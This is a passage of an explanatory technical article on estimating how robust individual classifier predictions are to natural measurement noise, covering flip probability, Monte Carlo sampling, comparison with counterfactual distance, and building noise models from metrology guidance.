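# Estimating how robust a classifier's predictions are to natural input noise by Monte Carlo sampling

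## What is estimated: the probability that a prediction survives input noise

A classifier takes measurements (its features) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "disease" or "no disease". The measurements are rarely exact, because sensors are noisy, instruments round, and people make recording mistakes. The probabilistic robustness of a prediction is the probability that its label stays the same when errors of the expected kind and size disturb the input. Analysts usually estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They generate many randomly disturbed copies of the input, run the classifier on each, and calculate the fraction that keep the original label.

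A blood test for early pancreatic cancer is a typical use. The test combines readings of five markers into a score, and a fixed cutoff turns the score into a positive or negative result. Readings differ slightly when a laboratory measures the same blood twice, and validation experiments establish the typical percentage difference for each marker. *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature* reports a simulation of this variation. The developers created 1,000 simulated re-measurements of each clinical sample from an earlier study, randomly shifting every reading up or down in proportion to its marker's percentage. They recomputed the score each time and recorded the share of results that matched the original. A doctor would want to know this share, because two patients can both test positive when one has a share of 0.99 and the other has a share of 0.55.

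The test's overall accuracy does not show how likely a particular prediction is to survive input noise. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, a review of machine learning in clinical laboratories, warns that confidence intervals around a model's general performance are not sufficient for individual outputs. It recommends Monte Carlo simulation as one way to carry measurement uncertainty through a model, particularly a nonlinear one.

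### The flip probability

The test point, x, is the input whose prediction the analyst is examining. A perturbation, ε, is a change to x that arises by chance or accident. Adversarial robustness, the more familiar research topic, instead concerns whether any change within a set size can alter the prediction, however improbable that change is in ordinary use. The noise model is the probability distribution of perturbations that the analyst assumes around x. Its density is written pₓ(ε), with the subscript x because the noise may differ from one test point to another.

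The classifier f divides the space of possible inputs into regions with one label each, and the border between two such regions is a decision boundary. When a perturbed copy of the test point lands in a region with another label, that is a flip. An indicator function records it:

L(x, ε) = 1 if f(x + ε) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise.

The flip probability is the integral of this indicator times the noise density, over all possible perturbations:

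P(x) = ∫ L(x, ε) pₓ(ε) dε.

The integral P(x) is the probability that noise changes the label, because only perturbations that change the label contribute their density. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label stays the same, R(x) = 1 − P(x). For categorical features, a sum over the possible values replaces the integral.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, proposed this measure for individual predictions and named it real-world-robustness. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, preferred the name probabilistic robustness. The formula above is corrected, because Scher and Trügler's printed integral has an extra denominator and Schweimer and Scher's first printed integral omits the density.

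Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets the probability as the proportion of an infinite sequence of independent perturbations that leave the output unchanged. A robustness of 0.96 means that, in the long run, 96% of perturbed copies keep the label. Zhao's definition also restricts perturbations to a ball of fixed radius around the test point, as much of the machine-learning literature does. This is a special case of the integral in which the noise distribution, unlike a normal distribution, assigns zero probability outside the ball.

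The definition applies to any classifier that an analyst can run on new inputs, regardless of how it was built. Scher and Trügler point out that even a set of hand-written rules would qualify.

### A linear classifier with two features

The integral has an exact solution for some classifiers, which makes them useful for checking a sampling method. One example is a classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, that predicts class 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0 and class 0 otherwise. The test point is (1, 1), so the sum is 2 and the prediction is class 1. Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8.

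A perturbed copy has the sum 2 + ε₁ + ε₂, so the prediction flips when ε₁ + ε₂ is −2 or less. The sum of two independent normal errors is also normal, with variance 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 and standard deviation about 1.131. The value −2 lies 2/1.131 ≈ 1.768 standard deviations below the mean, so the flip probability is 0.0385, or roughly one perturbed copy in 26. The probabilistic robustness is therefore 0.9615.

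The same steps work for any linear classifier with two classes and normal noise. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights (one per feature), w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant offset. The label depends on whether the score is above or below zero. Let the noise have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each feature's error on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. A perturbation changes the score by w·ε, which is normal with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw (wᵀ is w written as a row). If the original score is positive, a flip requires w·ε to fall below minus the score. If it is negative, the mirror image holds, with the same probability. In both cases

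R(x) = Φ( |w·x + b| / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The numerator is the size of the score, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the change that noise makes to the score. With w = (1, 1), b = 0 and Σ holding 0.64 twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is Φ(2/√1.28) = Φ(1.768) = 0.9615, as before.

Only noise that changes the score can flip the prediction. An error that raised x₁ by exactly as much as it lowered x₂ would move the point parallel to the boundary and never cause a flip, however large it was. The formula also never gives a probability below 0.5, because a straight boundary leaves at least half of a symmetric noise distribution on the test point's own side. With a curved boundary, the probability can fall below 0.5, because a test point can lie in a small region of one class surrounded by the other.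 Scher and Trügler computed the measure for a neural network that predicts reduced visibility at the airport of Graz, Austria, and found no test point below 0.5. They add that this need not be true of a good classifier.

The measure also differs from the confidence that many classifiers report with their predictions. Suppose the classifier in the example is a logistic regression, which converts the score into a class probability. At (1, 1), with weights (1, 1), that probability is 0.88. Multiplying both weights by ten raises it above 0.99999, but the boundary does not move and the robustness is still 0.9615, because the factor of ten cancels between numerator and denominator.

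When every feature has independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to Φ(d/σ), where d is the straight-line distance from the test point to the boundary. In the example d is √2 ≈ 1.414, and 1.414/0.8 is again 1.768. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation in reverse to infer the distance from the error rate. An error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 puts the boundary of a linear model about 0.23 away, whatever the number of features. They then tested the linear prediction on neural networks for image recognition, using the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate. The exact distance is infeasible to compute for such networks, so they used the distance to the nearest error that a search algorithm could find. Most test points lay close to the linear prediction.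 This suggests that the linear formula is useful as a rough guide, but the comparison covers only noise of equal size on every pixel.

Scher and Trügler solve a linear case in which the boundary is parallel to one axis. The noise density printed in their appendix is missing a π, but the final result is correct and agrees with the general formula above.

Decision trees allow an exact answer too. A tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold, so its thresholds cut the feature space into rectangular boxes, each with a single label. Schweimer and Scher integrate the noise density over every box that shares the test point's label and add up the results. The computation grows with the number of boxes, which is found by adding one to each feature's number of thresholds and multiplying the results. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion boxes, so Schweimer and Scher save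 time by skipping boxes far out in the tail of the noise. Neural networks come with no comparable list of regions to integrate over, and neither do classifiers whose inner workings are hidden, so the probability is estimated by sampling instead.

### Where the measure comes from

Medical laboratories simulated noise around individual samples before the machine-learning papers of 2018 and 2019 did. *Characterization of uncertainty in the classification of multivariate assays* describes the procedure for PAM50, a gene-expression test that sorts breast tumours into subtypes. The procedure combines a modest number of laboratory measurements of the assay's error with Monte Carlo simulation around each tumour sample. Most classifications of samples from a clinical trial were highly reproducible, but for a non-negligible number of tumours, many simulated copies were assigned a different subtype.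 The paper proposes a score card that gives clinicians the probability of such a change.

In machine learning, the term "flip probability" comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-P, a collection of image sequences, each with more than 30 frames, that start with an ordinary photograph and continue with slightly altered versions of it. For random noise, they compared the label of each noisy frame with that of the clean first frame. For gradual changes such as tilting or brightening, they compared each frame with the one before. The flip probability was the share of comparisons across all sequences in which the label differed. It describes a network as a whole, so a user cannot use it to judge how robust the prediction for a single photograph is.

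At about the same time, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues worked with single inputs in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Besides the network, their framework uses a noise model, which they call an "input model", and a function that is zero or more exactly when something undesirable happens. For a change of label, that function is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. The probability of the undesirable event is then the integral of a 0/1 indicator times the density, the same form as above. They wanted to estimate this probability because formal verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a region causes a failure, doesn't measure how robust a network is once someone finds a counterexample, and most applications can tolerate a small probability of failure.

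Scher and Trügler adapt Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition by applying it to one test point at a time and letting the noise model vary between test points. For example, a temperature sensor may be less precise in very hot weather than in mild weather. A percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a value near either limit can be off by more in one direction than in the other. In their airport example, each hour of weather data has its own covariance matrix. Two test points with identical scores can then have quite different robustness because one hour's weather data is less certain than the other's.

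These lines of work are not fully connected. A table in Zhao's survey lists fifteen papers with estimators for probabilistic robustness and related measures, nearly all about image classification. It does not include Scher and Trügler's paper.

### An unchanged label and a correct label

The definition compares the labels that the classifier assigns to the perturbed copy and to the test point, and does not use the true class. Suppose the point (1, 1) in the example really belongs to class 0, so the classifier is wrong about it. The point's probabilistic robustness is still 0.9615, so the classifier would probably make the same mistake on a second measurement of similar quality.

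A different measure is the probability that the perturbed copy gets the correct label. For the misclassified point this is 0.0385, since the prediction becomes correct only if the noise flips it, while the probability that the prediction stays the same is 0.9615. Hendrycks and Dietterich's "perturbation robustness" compares a prediction with the prediction on the clean image, and their "corruption robustness" compares it with the true label.

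*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions of failure that were in common use. "Prediction change" means that the perturbed input gets a different label from the original input. "Corrupted instance" means that the perturbed input gets a label other than the original input's true class. "Error region" means that the perturbed input gets a label other than its own true class, which is usually unknown. With measurement error, the true class is mostly unaffected by the perturbation, since a patient either has cancer or does not, whatever the assay reads. The remaining choice is whether to require that the prediction stay the same or that it be correct. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) observes that the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide if the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation does not change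 the true class. The corrupted-instance definition also agrees with them under those conditions.

Three recent papers are less careful. They describe probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged, but use formulas for how often it equals the true label. These papers are *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026).

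The difference affects how to read the medical study's results. One of its networks, ResNet-18, classifies 90.68% of clean tissue images correctly and scores 62.84% for probabilistic robustness under one of two brightness changes. If a disturbance never changed a predicted label, the true-label formula averaged over the whole test set would give 90.68%, and the unchanged-label definition would give 100%. If the reported 62.84% is also a whole-test-set average of the true-label formula, attributing its whole shortfall from 100% to instability would overstate the instability, because up to 9.32 points come from images that the network misclassifies without any noise.

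The choice between the two measures depends on the question and on whether the true class is known. The correct-label version requires the true class, which is often unknown when the classifier is used to make a decision. Scher and Trügler chose the unchanged-label version with such cases in mind. In their example, an insurance company uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for a product. If a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the company would like to show that slightly different inputs would have given the same result. It could also check every prediction in advance and pass the fragile ones to a human assessor, but this check would miss applicants whom the classifier rejects wrongly but robustly.

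## Why distance to the nearest changed prediction is not enough

A popular alternative to the flip probability is the counterfactual distance, which needs no noise model. A counterfactual is an input x′ that gets a different label from x, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). The counterfactual distance is the smallest d(x, x′) over all counterfactuals, where d is a distance function that the analyst chooses. The analyst uses this distance as a robustness score, with a larger distance meaning a more robust prediction.

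Counterfactuals can also explain decisions. A rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved with $5,000 more income and a credit score 30 points higher. An attacker looking for the smallest alteration that changes a label solves the same minimisation problem, so Scher and Trügler use "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" interchangeably.

### How CERTIFAI finds the distance

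*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) searches for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's predictions. The algorithm starts from random inputs that the classifier labels differently from the test point. An input's fitness is the reciprocal of its distance from the test point, so closer inputs are fitter. In each round, the algorithm selects the fittest inputs, changes some of their feature values at random, swaps values between some of them, and discards any that now get the test point's label. After a set number of rounds, the closest remaining input is the counterfactual. For tabular data, the distance combines absolute differences in the numerical features with mismatches in the categorical ones. For images, it is the reciprocal of a similarity index that matches human judgement better than pixel-by-pixel differences do.

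The published robustness score, CERScore, is the average of these distances over many inputs, so it describes a whole classifier. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it was 1.17 for the network Inception-v3, 1.08 for MobileNet and 1.06 for ResNet-50. The three networks rank in the same order on an earlier score that requires access to a network's gradients. Sharma and colleagues also compared a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. All three had a test accuracy of 95.67%, but their normalised scores were 0.132, 0.235 and 0.241. A developer could use this difference to choose between them.

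Scher and Trügler conclude that the distance from a single test point to the nearest changed prediction generally does not show how well the prediction at that point withstands noise.

### When distance and probability agree

When the boundary is flat and the noise is equally large in every direction, probabilistic robustness is Φ(d/σ), as the previous section showed. It therefore rises with the distance d, and an analyst who knows σ can convert one measure into the other.

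A weaker condition is enough for distance to rank test points by robustness. Noise can be larger in some directions than in others, as long as its covariance matrix is the same at every test point. With a single flat boundary, the resulting change in the score has the same standard deviation at every point, so the point farthest from the boundary is still the most robust.

Even in the favourable case of a linear boundary, the distance to the boundary can be much smaller than the noise when errors are rare. In the linear example from Ford and colleagues, the boundary is about 0.23 away from the image. If the image has 3,072 features, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Yet 99% of the copies cause no error, because most of a random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary.

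Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a related result for nearly flat decision boundaries. The distance from a test point to a label change in a random direction is roughly √n times the shortest distance to a label change in any direction, where n is the number of features. The boundary curvature their condition allows shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They found that the result accurately described several image-recognition networks.

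Ford and colleagues compared training methods for neural networks and found that the two measures can still respond differently. Training on noisy images increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate more than training on adversarial examples did, but adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would imply. A developer could therefore choose a different network depending on the measure used.

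### Why the two measures come apart

Counterfactual distance and flip probability can disagree, most simply because the decision boundary is curved. Suppose two test points have the same noise and the same counterfactual distance. The boundary wraps around the first point, so perturbations in many directions reach another class soon after that distance. It bends away from the second, so only perturbations in a narrow range of directions do. The first point has a higher flip probability, but counterfactual distance does not reflect this because it is measured in only one direction.

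Even with a flat boundary, two test points at the same distance from it can differ in robustness if the noise is stretched along different directions at each point. Suppose both points are 1 unit from the boundary. At one, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 towards the boundary and 2 parallel to it, so the robustness is Φ(1/0.5) = 0.977. At the other, the two standard deviations are swapped, so the robustness is Φ(1/2) = 0.691. When the boundary has several pieces facing different ways, the same problem arises even if the stretched noise is identical at every point, because the noise may be large towards one piece and small towards another.

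The closest counterfactual to an input can be far from any plausible measurement error. In a medical example from Sharma and colleagues, a neural network classified a patient as at risk of diabetes. The closest counterfactual lowered the patient's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1 and left all other features unchanged. Sharma and colleagues object that no patient could achieve this, and their method lets users restrict how far each feature may change. An error in weighing or measuring the patient would be just as unlikely to produce a drop that large.

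The size of the region with another label matters too. A small region close to the test point can have the same probability as a large region farther away. Suppose a classifier has one feature, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. For one test point, the only region with another label is a thin strip between 1 and 1.1 units above it. For another, the only such region is everything more than 2 units above it. The flip probability is 0.023 in both cases, although the nearest changed prediction is twice as far from the second point. Schweimer and Scher similarly criticize distance scores because a single adversarial example close to a test point can have a huge influence on the evaluation.

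### Why noise density does not repair the score

An analyst who knows the noise model might replace the distance with the noise density at the counterfactual, and treat a low density as a sign of a robust prediction. This ranks the two points with stretched noise correctly. The density is 0.022 for the point with robustness 0.977, and 0.140 for the point with robustness 0.691.

Comparing the noise density at the nearest changed prediction fails for the thin strip. The density is 0.242 at the near edge of the strip and 0.054 at 2 units away, so the first point would seem more than four times as fragile as the second, but their flip probabilities are the same. The flip probability adds up density over the whole region with another label, and the density at a single location does not measure the size of that region.

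### A worked example with a right-angled boundary

A classifier in Scher and Trügler's appendix shows the effect of the boundary's shape exactly. It predicts class 1 if x₁ > a₁ and x₂ > a₂, and class 0 otherwise. The boundary is a right angle with its corner at (a₁, a₂), which a two-level decision tree could produce. The noise in the two features is independent and normal, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂.

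A test point in class 1 keeps its label only if both features stay above their thresholds. Because the errors are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

R(x) = Φ((x₁ − a₁)/σ₁) · Φ((x₂ − a₂)/σ₂).

The counterfactual distance is the smaller of x₁ − a₁ and x₂ − a₂. The larger one has no effect on it.

The appendix prints the solution for a corner at (1, 2). With both standard deviations set to 1, three test points give the following values:

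| Test point | Counterfactual distance | Noise density at the counterfactual | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 3), near the corner | 1.0 | 0.097 | 0.292 |
| B = (2, 7), far from the corner | 1.0 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| C = (2.2, 3.2), near the corner | 1.2 | 0.077 | 0.217 |

Points A and B are equally far from their nearest edge, but A's flip probability is almost twice as high. A is 1 unit from both edges, so its robustness is 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.708. B is 1 unit from one edge and 5 units from the other, which noise almost never crosses, so its robustness is 0.841.

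Both scores can rank two points in the wrong order. Point C is farther from the boundary than B, and the density at its counterfactual is lower, so C is more robust than B by both scores. But C's flip probability is higher, at 0.217 against 0.159.

Outside the corner, distance instead overstates the chance of a flip. The class-0 point (0, 1) is √2 ≈ 1.41 units from the corner, its nearest boundary point. Noise must push both features upwards to flip its prediction, which happens with probability 0.025. A class-0 point at the same distance from a long straight edge has a flip probability of 0.079.

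The discrepancy can grow with the number of features. With a decision tree, a test point may lie close to many sides of its rectangular box. If the point is one standard deviation from a side in each of ten features, and every side borders another class, its robustness is 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, even though the counterfactual distance is still one standard deviation.

For a flat boundary, measuring distance in units of the noise's standard deviation would solve the problem of stretched noise. Structural engineers have long used such a rescaled distance as a first approximation to the probability that a structure fails, but it can be wrong when the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is curved. Scher and Trügler accept that a different distance function could account for part of the problem, but the boundary can still lie at different distances in different directions. Rescaling would change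 nothing in the table, where both standard deviations are already 1.

### The comparison on Iris and Ionosphere

Scher and Trügler then tested whether the two measures also disagree for trained classifiers. They reduced the Iris dataset to two classes and scaled its features to unit variance. They trained a random forest of 10 trees with a maximum depth of 3 on two thirds of the data and used the remaining third as test points. For the Ionosphere dataset of radar measurements, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each on 32 continuous features.

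For every test point, they estimated probabilistic robustness from 10,000 draws of multivariate normal noise. They also searched for the closest counterfactual and divided its distance by the largest distance among the test points to get a score from 0 to 1. They calculated the correlation between the two measures at each of several noise scales.

The measures were correlated, but they ranked the test points in a partly different order. Scher and Trügler put more weight on the order than on the correlation. This is reasonable because probabilistic robustness levels off near 1 for points far from the boundary, while distance keeps growing, so the linear correlation would be below 1 even if the rankings were identical.

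The correlation also depended on the noise scale, and even at the scale where it was highest, distance was an imperfect substitute for probabilistic robustness. That scale depends on the classifier, whereas the scale of the actual noise depends on the application, so there is little reason to expect the two to match.

In the main comparison, the noise was independent and equally large in every feature, so stretched noise cannot explain the different rankings. The shape of the boundary is probably the main cause. The counterfactual searches may also have contributed, because they find only approximate solutions, and the library used for Iris had convergence problems on Ionosphere, where Scher and Trügler had to use another method. Chance may have contributed too. A point with a flip probability of 0.0001 produces only one flip in 10,000 draws on average, so the order among the most robust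 points is partly due to chance. However, correlations above 0.999 between repeated runs suggest that chance had little effect on the estimates as a whole.

Scher and Trügler describe these experiments as mainly illustrative. They chose the noise for convenience and do not claim that it resembles the errors in real flower or radar measurements. The results show that the rankings can differ for ordinary trained classifiers, but they do not show how often this would mislead a user in practice. The two measures also differed in the airport example, which is closer to an application. Distances alone could not have shown that no prediction there fell below 0.5.

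### When distance is the better measure

Distance is the right measure when an attacker chooses the perturbation, because the attacker looks for an input that changes the label, no matter how rarely noise would produce it. Zhao considers worst-case measures particularly relevant to security, and probabilities more practical where nobody is trying to cause an error. Sharma and colleagues present CERScore mainly as a measure of resistance to attack, so Scher and Trügler's criticism applies more to its use as a general robustness score than to its original purpose.

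*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) observes that the probability of an unchanged label generalises adversarial robustness when the noise cannot leave a ball of fixed radius. If no input in the ball has a different label, the probability is exactly 1. If a tiny region of the ball has a different label, the probability falls slightly below 1, while the worst-case result changes from robust to not robust.

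Distance also requires no noise model, which may be hard to obtain, but the analyst must still decide how to compare changes in different features. Sharma and colleagues scale numerical features by their typical spread in the training data, when those data are available. This spread reflects differences between people or objects and can be very different from the measurement error. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) separately criticizes CERTIFAI's fitness function for considering only distance and not other useful properties of an explanation, such as changing few features.

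Methods that improve worst-case robustness often improve robustness to noise too. In a benchmark of 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved both, in most cases more than methods designed for random perturbations did. Those methods gave higher accuracy on clean images but less protection against attacks. These results compare whole classifiers, and the two kinds of robustness can still rank two predictions by the same classifier differently.

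If d is the exact distance to the nearest counterfactual, no perturbation shorter than d can change the label, so the flip probability is at most the probability that a perturbation is longer than d. With two features, normal noise of equal standard deviation in each, and d equal to two standard deviations, this limit is 0.135. With ten features it is 0.947, which guarantees almost nothing. A search that misses the closest counterfactual will also overestimate d, so the limit it gives will be too low. For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found a misclassified image 0.189 away when they searched for one particular wrong label, and another only 0.024 away when they allowed any wrong label.

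## Building the model of expected noise

The analyst must choose a noise model before the flip probability has a value. The classifier does not determine this choice, so someone who knows how the data are produced has to make it. Scher and Trügler call this the first challenge of their method. They outline a few basic forms and leave the rest to practitioners, because the right noise model depends on the application.

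The expert must say which features are noisy. In a clinic, a patient's age may come from an official register and be exact, while blood pressure varies from one reading to the next. For each noisy feature, the expert must specify the typical size of the error, the shape of its distribution (whether errors are as likely to be upward as downward, and how often they are large) and any limits on the feature's value. The expert must also know whether the size of the error depends on that value, and whether errors in different features tend to occur together.

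If a feature is calculated from other features, the analyst should perturb those features and then recalculate it. Suppose a classifier uses height, weight and body mass index (BMI). If someone types a height of 1.75 m as 1.57 m for a patient who weighs 70 kg, the calculated BMI rises from 22.9 to 28.4. Perturbing the three features separately would create patients whose BMI does not match their height and weight.

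### From information to a distribution

Metrologists, who study measurement, also have to describe the uncertainty of inputs before they can calculate its effect. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), uses Monte Carlo sampling to carry uncertainty through a model with any number of inputs and one output. The output is a measured quantity rather than a class label, but the guide's rules for assigning distributions to the inputs are useful for classifiers too.

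When repeated readings are available, the guide derives the distribution from them with Bayes' theorem. Otherwise, it often uses the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions consistent with the known facts, the analyst picks the one with the largest entropy, −∫ g(x) ln g(x) dx, where g is the density. This is roughly the most spread-out distribution possible given those facts, so it adds as little information as possible beyond them.

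These are some of the rules in JCGM (2008):

| What the analyst knows | Distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a lower limit a and an upper limit b | Uniform | (b − a)/√12 |
| The value is the sum of two uniform quantities of equal width, and lies between a and b | Triangular | (b − a)/√24 |
| The value cycles sinusoidally between a and b | Arc sine (U-shaped) | (b − a)/√8 |
| A best estimate and a standard deviation u | Normal | u |
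| A best estimate x of a quantity that cannot be negative | Exponential | x |
| A count of q objects | Gamma | √(q + 1) |

Rounding is the simplest case. If a thermometer displays whole degrees, the rounding error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. There is usually no reason to favour any value in that range, so a uniform distribution fits, with a standard deviation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.289. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would wrongly put about 8% of the errors outside the range.

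The limits may be inexact. In an example from the guide, a certificate gives a voltage as 10.0 V ± 0.1 V. The 0.1 is probably rounded, so the real half-width could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 V. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation from 0.058 to 0.060 V, which would rarely affect a classifier.

A t-distribution describes the uncertainty of an average of repeated readings. It resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, because a few readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For example, if a laboratory measures a sample four times and gets 5.1, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.1, the average is 5.1 and the standard deviation of the readings, s, is 0.163. The t-distribution for the average has a scale of s/√4 = 0.082, and its 95% interval extends 0.26 to either side of 5.1. With a normal distribution of the same scale, the interval would extend only 0.16.

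This t-distribution describes the average of the four readings. If the classifier normally receives a single reading, dividing by √4 makes the modeled noise too small. An analyst who copies a standard deviation from a laboratory report therefore needs to know whether it refers to single readings or to averages.

JCGM lists historical data, calibrations and expert judgement as sources of information when repeated readings are missing. It asks the analyst to record the reason for each choice, and holds the person who formulates the model ultimately responsible for the quality of the results.

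The guide accepts expert judgement but has no procedure for questioning experts. In a structured elicitation, the analyst asks several experts the same questions before they hear one another's answers. The questions should be about errors the experts have seen, because few people can reliably estimate a standard deviation. For example, a nurse might estimate that nine out of ten blood pressure readings are within 8 units of the correct value. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, the standard deviation is 8/1.645 ≈ 4.9. The analyst can then generate some perturbed records and ask the experts whether they look realistic. If the experts disagree, the analyst can repeat the robustness estimate with each expert's noise model.

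### Limits and skewed errors

A normal distribution has no limits, so normal noise can push a value near the edge of its range past that edge. If a sensor reads 98% relative humidity with a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise puts a quarter of the perturbed copies above 100%.

Analysts commonly repair impossible copies by either discarding them and drawing again or setting them to exactly 100%. Discarding them lowers the average of the copies to 96.7%, while setting them to 100% leaves a quarter of all copies at that value. Setting them to 100% is appropriate if the instrument itself reports 100% whenever its internal reading is higher. The choice could change the flip probability considerably if a decision tree has a threshold at 99.5%.

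Some errors are proportional to the value, as with the blood markers in the pancreatic cancer test. Multiplying the reading by the exponential of a normal error keeps every copy positive and makes the noise larger for larger readings. It also skews the noise, since doubling and halving are equally likely but doubling moves the value twice as far. Delays can be more strongly skewed. A clerk who enters an event after it happened may record the time late but rarely early, and the noise model should then have a nonzero mean.

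### Errors with a common cause

Listing a distribution for each feature is sufficient only if the errors are independent. For example, two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference share a calibration error. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and each thermometer's own random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, each reading has an error variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The covariance between the two readings' errors is 0.16.

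If a classifier uses the difference between the two temperatures, the shared error cancels out and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.42. If it uses their sum, the shared error counts twice and the standard deviation is 0.91. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.71 in both cases.

For continuous features, Scher and Trügler suggest a multivariate normal distribution as the easiest option where it is appropriate. The analyst must supply a covariance matrix, which for ten features contains ten variances and 45 covariances. Few experts could state that many covariances directly. JCGM notes that expressing the inputs in terms of more basic, independent quantities may remove the dependencies. The thermometer example does this with three errors, from which all the variances and covariances follow.

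JCGM also requires the covariance matrix to be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the features has an error variance above zero unless all the weights are zero.

Correlated errors can also have different shapes, such as a uniform error in one feature and a skewed error in another. Schweimer and Scher handle this case with a construction called NORTA, short for "normal to anything". The analyst chooses a distribution for each feature's error and a rank correlation for each pair of features. A rank correlation measures how closely two errors agree in their order from smallest to largest, and ignores their exact sizes. Generating a perturbation takes three steps:

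1. Draw one standard normal number z for each feature, with suitable correlations between them.
2. Convert each z to the probability Φ(z). The results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. Treat each result as a percentile of that feature's own error distribution, and look up the error at that percentile.

Suppose the first feature's error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second feature's error is exponential with a mean of 2. If step 1 produces 1.0 and 0.6, step 2 gives 0.841 and 0.726. The sampled errors are then 0.341, the 84.1st percentile of the uniform distribution, and 2.59, the 72.6th percentile of the exponential distribution.

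Steps 2 and 3 preserve the order of the values, so they don't change the rank correlation. The correlation to use in step 1 is 2 sin(πρ/6), where ρ is the desired rank correlation. For ρ = 0.5, it is 0.518.

Schweimer and Scher apply the construction in reverse to compute exact probabilities for the boxes of a decision tree. They convert each threshold to a percentile of the noise, then to the corresponding standard normal value. In the example, a threshold 2.59 above the test point on the second feature becomes 0.6. After the conversion, the noise is multivariate normal, and they can integrate it over the boxes as before.

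NORTA reproduces the chosen shapes and rank correlations, but it may not capture other kinds of dependence. For example, two sensors might have unrelated errors on most days but both have large errors during a power failure. A single rank correlation describes this poorly, and a noise model with a separate component for power failures would be better.

### Recorded values and true values

A test point is usually a recorded value, so it already contains an error. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the perturbed copies represent the unknown true value or a repeat reading. These are easy to confuse but have different distributions.

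Suppose that each reading of a true value t has an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The recorded value is t + e₁ and a repeat reading would be t + e₂. The recorded value differs from the true value by e₁, which has variance σ², but the two readings differ by e₂ − e₁, which has variance 2σ² because both contain an error. A laboratory can therefore estimate σ from pairs of readings by dividing the standard deviation of the differences within pairs by √2. If that standard deviation is 0.7, the estimate is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49.

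These variances describe the errors over many samples. Once we know the recorded value, the probable error also depends on how the true values are distributed. An unusually high recorded value is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, because there are fewer high true values than moderate ones.

The effect is easy to calculate when the true values and the errors are both normally distributed. Let the true values have mean m and variance τ², let the errors have variance σ², and let k = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Given a recorded value x, the true value is normal with mean m + k(x − m) and variance kσ². A repeat reading has the same mean, but its variance is kσ² + σ² because it has its own error. If the true values vary much more than the errors, k is close to 1, so the variance is close to σ² for the true value and 2σ² for the repeat reading.

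For example, a screening test with σ = 1 might record a value 2 units above the cutoff for a positive result. The table compares a population whose true values are widely spread to one in which most people are healthy and the true values average 2 units below the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 2.

| What the perturbed copies stand for | Robustness, true values widely spread | Robustness, most people healthy |
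|---|---|---|
| The true value | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| A repeat reading | 0.921 | 0.814 |

The usual practice is to add noise with standard deviation σ to the recorded value. This gives 0.977, which is right for only one of the four cases.

A noise model can represent what a repeat reading might show, as when a patient wonders whether a second blood test would give the same result, or what the true value might be, as when an insurance applicant suspects a mistake in their file. The simulated re-measurements of the pancreatic cancer test are meant to represent repeat readings. If the percentages used to generate them describe the error of a single reading, the simulated results lie closer to the recorded ones than real repeats would.

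### Categories

Categorical features, such as occupation or blood group, cannot change by a small amount. Scher and Trügler suggest describing their noise with a transition matrix, which has m rows and m columns for a feature with m possible values. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that noise changes value i into value j. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of no change, and each row sums to 1.

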